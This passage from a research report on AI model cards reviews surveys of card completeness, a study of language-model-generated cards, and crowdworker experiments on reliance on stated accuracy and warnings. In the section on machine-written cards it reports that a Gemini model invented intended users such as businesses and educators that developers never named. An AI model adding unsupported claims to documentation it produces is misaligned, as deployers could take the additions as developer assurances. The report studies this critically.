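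Most of the sentiment models' cards have been shown to omit information, but not to state anything false. A reader who sees an F1 score of 0.74 without the name of the dataset can't judge whether the score applies to their own texts.

### Why the surveys disagree

Later surveys differ widely on how many cards cover a model's limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards by whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to extract standard fields from the pages of 97,940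 models. The pages averaged 19.5% for model-card information, a combined measure that covers datasets and safety risks as well as limitations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a check of 18 popular cards.

| Survey | Method | Cards that covered limits or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Keyword search | 17.4% (limitations) |
| Kadasi and colleagues | Human readers | 4% (risks and limitations), 1% (out-of-scope uses) |
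| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Three grades of detail | About 60% (out-of-scope uses) |
| Chae and colleagues | Keyword search | 75.2% (any safety-specific field) |
| *Learning From the Best* | Keyword search | 67% (intended use, limitations, risks or misuse) |

Most of the spread probably comes from which cards the researchers chose and what they counted. Popular general-purpose models tend to come from large companies with staff to write cards, while many sentiment models are small projects. A keyword search counts passing mentions that a human reader might find inadequate. Searches can also miss information under unexpected headings, and *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in its 100 cards, including 97 for information about usage. The extraction program recorded a meaningful description for only 211 of the 97,940 models, so it probably missed many. The table therefore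 can't show whether cards have improved since 2022.

The high figure from Chae's team is also weak evidence of quality. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. A deployer can't act on such a warning, because it applies to nearly every language model. The team also found that Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so a deployer who reads both may not learn that the policy exists.

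Leading developers publish much fuller documents. In the Atlas comparison of five of these documents, OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests by several outside organisations, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole. The same project used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Some leading companies earned about 80% of the points, while most providers earned less than 60%. The largest gaps were in reporting on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 points, and hallucinations, where they lost 124. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not whether it was true, and the researchers did not compare them with human scores.

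### From a gap in a card to a failure in use

None of these surveys tracked models after deployment. The closest evidence comes from people who build products with models. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek et al., 2025) asked 30 engineers, data scientists and researchers to choose their five biggest difficulties from a list. For fitting a model into a product, 14 chose insufficient documentation of how the model works, 14 of how it was trained, and 13 of how to use it. Unrealistic expectations about what models can do were chosen by 15.

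For models already in use, 19 respondents chose silent failure, where the model gives a wrong answer without an error message, and 17 chose data unlike the training data. User feedback was the most common way to discover that a model was working badly. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and online groups, and most respondents had worked with models built specially for their product. Some of their complaints about documentation may therefore concern colleagues' documentation rather than public model cards. The published counts also don't show whether people with poor documentation had more failures.

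Because gaps are so common, finding one after a failure is weak evidence that the gap caused it. If 96% of sentiment models' cards omit risks and limitations, about 96 of every 100 failed deployments of these models would involve such a card even if cards had no effect on anyone's decisions. Researchers would need to compare how often deployments fail with and without the information, and account for the likelihood that careful developers both write better cards and build better models. Chae and colleagues suggest following models over time and running experiments on developers, but acknowledge that causation would still be hard to establish. Disclosing a limit also doesn't ensure that deployers will heed it, as companies built medical products on Whisper despite the warning on its card. The surveys do show that many deployers had no public account of a model's limits to misread or disregard.

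### Cards written by a language model

Writing a card takes time, and software already fills in parts of some. In the 2022 survey, model-building tools had generated about 85% of the environmental-impact sections. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried to automate the rest in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They took 48 popular models with long cards, removed the cards, and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research paper. Gemini had to cite a source for each fact and write "Insufficient information" where it found none.

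Language models also did the main accuracy check. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. The researchers did not verify these judgments by hand. Gemini was evaluating its own output, and the judges saw only the cited files, so they could have missed contradictions in other files. The result is an encouraging estimate, but it doesn't establish that 54% of the cards were correct.

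Most of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. In the card for Whisper large-v3, Gemini copied a technical setting of 80 from the research paper, although the model's configuration file gives 128. A reader who checked the citation would have found 80 in the paper and could easily have believed it.

The machine-written cards were blank in different places from the human ones.

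| Section | Blank in human cards (of 48) | Blank in machine-written cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |
| Evaluation datasets | 11 | 17 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |

Gemini more often filled in technical details that the human authors left out, including thresholds. It did worse on caveats and recommendations, perhaps because developers learn a model's weaknesses by working with it and don't record them in its files. A blank section is still better than an invented one, since the reader can see the gap.

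In a separate test, an earlier Gemini model invented information even though it only had to rearrange existing cards into a standard template. This time people checked the results. The typical card kept about 94% of its information, but the worst kept only 48%. In 15 of the 48 cards, the model made up or expanded the list of intended users, often adding groups such as businesses and educators that the developer hadn't mentioned. Toma and colleagues regard such additions as low-risk and easy to correct. That may be true for the developer, who knows whom the model is for, but a deployer who sees "businesses" under intended users could reasonably take it as the developer's assurance that the model is ready for commercial use.

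The generator depended heavily on research papers. When the team ran it without the papers for the 26 models that had one, the section on evaluation datasets was blank in 23 cards and the recommendations section was blank in 20. Many popular models have no paper, so the method would be least useful for models with little documentation from their developers.

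## Experiments on how people use stated accuracy and warnings

A more complete model card prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does. People first have to read and understand the relevant part. They may then choose a different model, or keep the one they have and rely on it only in the right cases. Any step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. For example, a buyer may understand a limit but never mention it to the staff who use the system. Researchers have mostly studied reliance, by paying members of the public to make decisions with an AI's help and varying the accuracy figure or warning they see. There is much less evidence from the professionals who choose and install models.

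### Stated accuracy and experience

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. For each of 40 speed dates, participants read about the two people and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

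In the first experiment, 1,994 participants saw the same predictions but different information about the model. Some read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of other cases, and the rest got no figure. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions on the 40 dates, 80% of them correct. Like many deployers, the participants who got a figure had a correct score that didn't describe the cases in front of them.

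One measure was how often participants gave way to the model:

switch fraction = answers changed to match the model / answers that first differed from the model's

Someone who disagrees with the model on 6 of 20 dates and then switches to its answer on 3 of those 6 has a switch fraction of 50%. Their final answers match the model's on 17 dates, or 85%, but they would have agreed on 14 of those anyway.

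Participants who saw a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's prediction more often than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in switching. After participants had made predictions about 20 dates, the researchers told them their own score and the model's. From then on, the stated accuracy accounted for 1.4% of the variation.

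The other two experiments varied how well the model did on the first 20 dates.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 dates | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Small |
| Second | 757 in two groups | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectable |
| | | 60% or 90% | 100% | Clear |
| Third | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Clear at all three levels |

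Participants who saw the model get 80% right could reasonably keep some faith in the stated figure, because 16 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But a model that was 90% accurate on such cases would get 11 or fewer of 20 right only about once in 17,000 tries, so participants who saw a score of 11 should have dropped the 90% figure. In the second experiment they seem to have done so. In the third, however, participants who had read "90%" still followed the model more than those who had read "50%", even after it had done little better than chance.

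Many users of real systems never see a score like the one on the feedback screen. A nurse who sends a patient home after a negative result may not learn that the result was wrong. Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people with little information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. Agreement is a poor test when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as a detective and a face search do when a suspect closely resembles the culprit.

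Giving people information about a system can also raise their trust in it in general. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults four types of information about a system, and all four made them trust its recommendations more. That helps when the recommendations are right, but a deployer can't assume a longer document will make staff more careful.

### When the cases are unlike the training data

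*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examined how people rely on a model under covariate shift, when the data differ from its training data. According to a summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on the model more in these cases, although it performed worse. They apparently did so because they thought their own performance was worse too.

People may rely on a model most in cases where they would do better alone. Suppose a person is right on 75% of ordinary cases and the model on 85%, while on unusual cases the person is right 60% of the time and the model 50%. The person notices that the unusual cases are harder. Relying more on the model would be sensible if it were still good at them, but the person can't see that its accuracy has dropped too.

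Warnings about unusual cases can help. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested such warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements*, using tasks in which people could adjust an algorithm's predictions. Participants should have made larger adjustments on cases unlike the training data than on ordinary ones. Those who saw both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar, and their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

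In a second experiment, warning participants about unusual cases reduced this distance by an average of 35%. Endorsing cases that resembled the training data reduced it by 28%, and using both labels reduced it by 49%. For example, if participants facing one kind of case miss the best prediction by 10 units, those facing a mixture miss it by 24 to 28, and both labels would reduce that to between 12 and 14. This assumes the gap was the same in both experiments. In a third experiment, the labels also worked for cases just outside the range of the training data.

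A model card can't produce such labels, because software has to compare each new case with the training data. The comparison is simple for a number such as a patient's age, because the program can check whether the training data included anyone that old. It is harder for a retinal photograph taken in a dim room, because no single value is out of range.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) covers images, audio and motion data. In its online study, participants trusted health predictions less, and were less willing to base a medical decision on them, when a low confidence score indicated unfamiliar data. A designer would want these reactions, but willingness doesn't show how many decisions would have been correct.

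Explanations of individual predictions have helped people less. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports randomised experiments on three tasks, with cases both like and unlike the training data. Participants found the AI's help more useful when they could explore its explanations interactively, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their biases.

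*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Both findings can fit with the earlier ones, since a person may listen to an AI too little in general and still too much when it is wrong. The drop in effort matters for products such as AI scribes, whose makers count on doctors to catch mistakes, because doctors may check confident mistakes least carefully.

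### Saying where a model fails

A single accuracy figure gives users no reason to treat one case differently from another. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether more specific information helps. They recruited 225 crowdworkers to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone, a third had an AI described as 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI with added descriptions of its weaknesses.

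Each participant judged 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases from one difficult group, and 1 of 5 from another. In the review task, the difficult groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared only on the ten difficult cases and gave the AI's accuracy for that type. Overall, the AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases (73%), so the 90% figure was wrong for this set. The researchers accepted this because a test with a true 90% accuracy would have taken too long.

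The possible benefit of the descriptions comes from dividing the work. If a person knows which group each case belongs to and who is better at it,

best accuracy from dividing the work = sum over groups of (share of cases × the higher of the person's and the AI's accuracy)

Participants working alone judged 56% of the reviews correctly. If they were equally good at all three kinds, they should have followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and themselves on the others, which gives

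(20/30) × 95% + (10/30) × 56% = 82%

That is 9 points better than following the AI every time. They could have done better still by reversing its answers on the difficult reviews. A review is either real or fake, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing its answers in both difficult groups would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%.

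Participants managed neither strategy. Those given descriptions judged more reviews correctly than those working alone (95% confidence interval, 6 to 22 percentage points), but still fewer than the AI by itself. Most of their gain came from the ordinary reviews, where they relied on the AI more. They did no better on the difficult ones, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override an answer they had reason to doubt.

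The descriptions were more useful for birds. Participants who had only the AI's answer did worse at telling red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers than participants working alone. Those who were told that the AI was unreliable at this distinction did not. In the tasks with more than two possible labels, the descriptions named the two classes the AI confused, which indicated the likely right answer as well as the likely mistake. On satellite images, people already scored about 90% alone, and neither form of help changed their overall accuracy.

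These results are weaker evidence for giving people specific descriptions than the paper's abstract suggests. On two tasks, the group with descriptions was more accurate overall than the people working alone, but it wasn't significantly more accurate on any task than the group that had the AI without descriptions. The woodpeckers are the clearest case of the descriptions themselves helping. Participants' ratings of how helpful and trustworthy the AI was also didn't differ significantly, although the descriptions changed how some of them used it. Asking hospital staff whether they trust an alarm may therefore not show how they respond to it.

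*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of presenting accuracy. Its 272 participants used census survey data to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's predictions. A third also learned that the AI was 80% accurate overall, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. The last group saw the overall figure and the AI's accuracy on similar people. A second model, trained to predict the first one's mistakes, supplied the figure for similar people.

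Participants performed better with any of the three kinds of accuracy information than with none. Those who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar people were better at telling when to trust it, and accuracy on similar people seemed to work slightly better. This is more encouraging than Cabrera's result, but participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, and many users don't get that feedback.

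The researchers also deliberately included some falsely reassuring figures. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 main cases. For four of these mistakes, the specific figure was below 80%, which was a correct warning. For the other four, it was above 80%, which made them look safer than average. A participant who rejected only the four flagged mistakes and otherwise followed the AI would have scored 36 out of 40, or 90%. Specific figures can mislead too, and the second model in this study was only 66% accurate at predicting mistakes.

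In both experiments, the specific information appeared beside the case it applied to. A model card gives it once, perhaps months earlier, and the user must remember it and recognise when it applies. The experiments are therefore better evidence for stating a product's limits in its interface than for adding another paragraph to its model card.

### Professionals reading and writing model cards

In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people as they looked at documentation for a language model that classifies text by sentiment. The first ten were experts in machine learning, language processing or ethics, and only six of them already knew about model cards. The other 20 were analysts who used such models at work without formal training in them.

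The experts doubted that a standard card would serve those analysts. One language researcher said that model cards look "like a summary of an academic paper". A policy researcher thought the card would be fantastic for an engineer but wasn't sure what a client would need. Others objected to unexplained terms such as precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity), and one ethics specialist said that definitions wouldn't help unless the card also explained why the numbers mattered.

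Crisan and colleagues designed an interactive card that let readers type in their own sentences, upload data and define groups of cases to examine. They concluded that careful design and interaction help non-experts orient themselves when using a model. They aimed in part to encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers question the model and then investigate. In effect, such a card lets an analyst do a small local validation. But the study used interviews, which can't show whether the analysts would have made better decisions with this card than with an ordinary one.

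Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, sorted 217 possible items of documentation into eight modules. They asked 23 developers and academics to compare this new format with existing documents for a general, a medical and a creative model. Participants preferred the new format for quick understanding in 58 of 62 answers, and said they would rather consult it in 61 of 63.

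Such large majorities are unlikely to be chance, but the test strongly favoured the new format. Participants first saw a briefing and a demonstration page. The order of the tasks and the position of the two versions never changed, so people may have been choosing a position or the version they thought was the researchers' own. Each person also answered several times, so the pooled counts are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers, who describe the study as a pilot, didn't time participants or check whether they had understood the documents.

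The format's scoring system raises a separate problem. Each item gets a weight equal to the share of 240 popular projects that document it:

weight = projects that document the item / 240

A developer can use the weights to decide what to write first. But Yang and colleagues say that the weights reflect common practice rather than importance. If 200 projects state the model's licence and 20 list uses the model is unsuitable for, the licence counts ten times as much. A buyer who overlooked this could take a high score as a sign that the card covers the model's limits, which most developers leave out.

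Other researchers have tried to improve how model cards are written. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for computational notebooks that prompts data scientists to complete a model card, especially its ethics sections, as they develop a model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, data scientists with the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the context of the model's development. The study doesn't show how deployers would use the resulting cards.

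### Reading, understanding and choosing

These studies provide less evidence about reading than about the other three steps. Crisan and Yang gave participants the documents and asked for comments, whereas a busy manager may never open the card. Yin and colleagues repeated the stated accuracy with every prediction, so the crowdworkers could hardly miss it. An experiment on reading would have to leave the document among a person's other work and record whether they opened it and which parts they looked at.

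Readers can prefer a layout or find it clear and still misunderstand the information in it. A direct way to test understanding is to ask them what a PPV of 12% means for the next alert, or whether a published result applies to a clinic with a different camera. Surveys of drivers' beliefs about Autopilot have a related weakness, because a wrong belief could come from advertising as easily as from a misread manual.

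Yin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Kennedy and others showed people randomly generated pairs of models for predicting reoffending and asked which they preferred. People paid most attention to the size of the training dataset, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. This is worrying for anyone who hopes a model card's description of the training data will steer buyers away from an unsuitable model, since a large dataset from the wrong population may be worse than a small one from the right population.

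Yin and colleagues also mention a survey by Kay and others, in which users judged whether classifiers in four hypothetical applications were good enough. The users tended to care more about sensitivity than PPV. Buyers with the same preference might accept a sensitive alarm and discover its false alerts only after installing it.

The experiment that added cards to 42 Hugging Face models measured downloads, which show what users chose but not whether they chose well. Even a buyer who wants to compare quality may be unable to. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that users often can't verify how good an AI system is before or after using it.

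### How far crowdworkers resemble deployment teams

The reliance experiments probably apply best to people who handle one case at a time and had no say in choosing the system, such as a nurse reading an alert. Even so, a nurse's situation differs greatly from that of the participants. Yin's participants earned $1.50, plus up to $4 for correct answers in one version of the first experiment. The bonus made no detectable difference, but the researchers warn that much higher stakes might, such as a doctor's life-or-death decision. Nurses also have training and colleagues to ask, and may use the same system for years.

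In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, doctors gained little from access to a model that scored well above them when it worked alone. This weakens the objection that trained professionals would use AI better than crowdworkers did. It doesn't confirm the crowdworker results, because the doctors may have gained little for different reasons.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a deployment team decides once, for thousands of future cases, whether to buy a system and where to set the threshold. The team can take weeks, question the vendor and test the system on local data, so the experiments could underestimate how well it can check a claim. But it also has to find the important sentence in documents that may run to hundreds of pages, under pressure from a budget or a deadline, so the experiments could overestimate how likely it is to notice a warning.

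A closer test would give hospital or company buyers a realistic set of documents and a description of their own site. Half would get a card that clearly states the evaluated conditions, and half would get the same card without those conditions. The buyers would choose a model, set a threshold and estimate how many alerts would be false. The researchers would then compare the buyers' answers with results from the site's data. If the clear card raised the share of good decisions from 50% to 70%, the experiment would need about 93 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 186 is roughly eight times the number of people in Yang's study.
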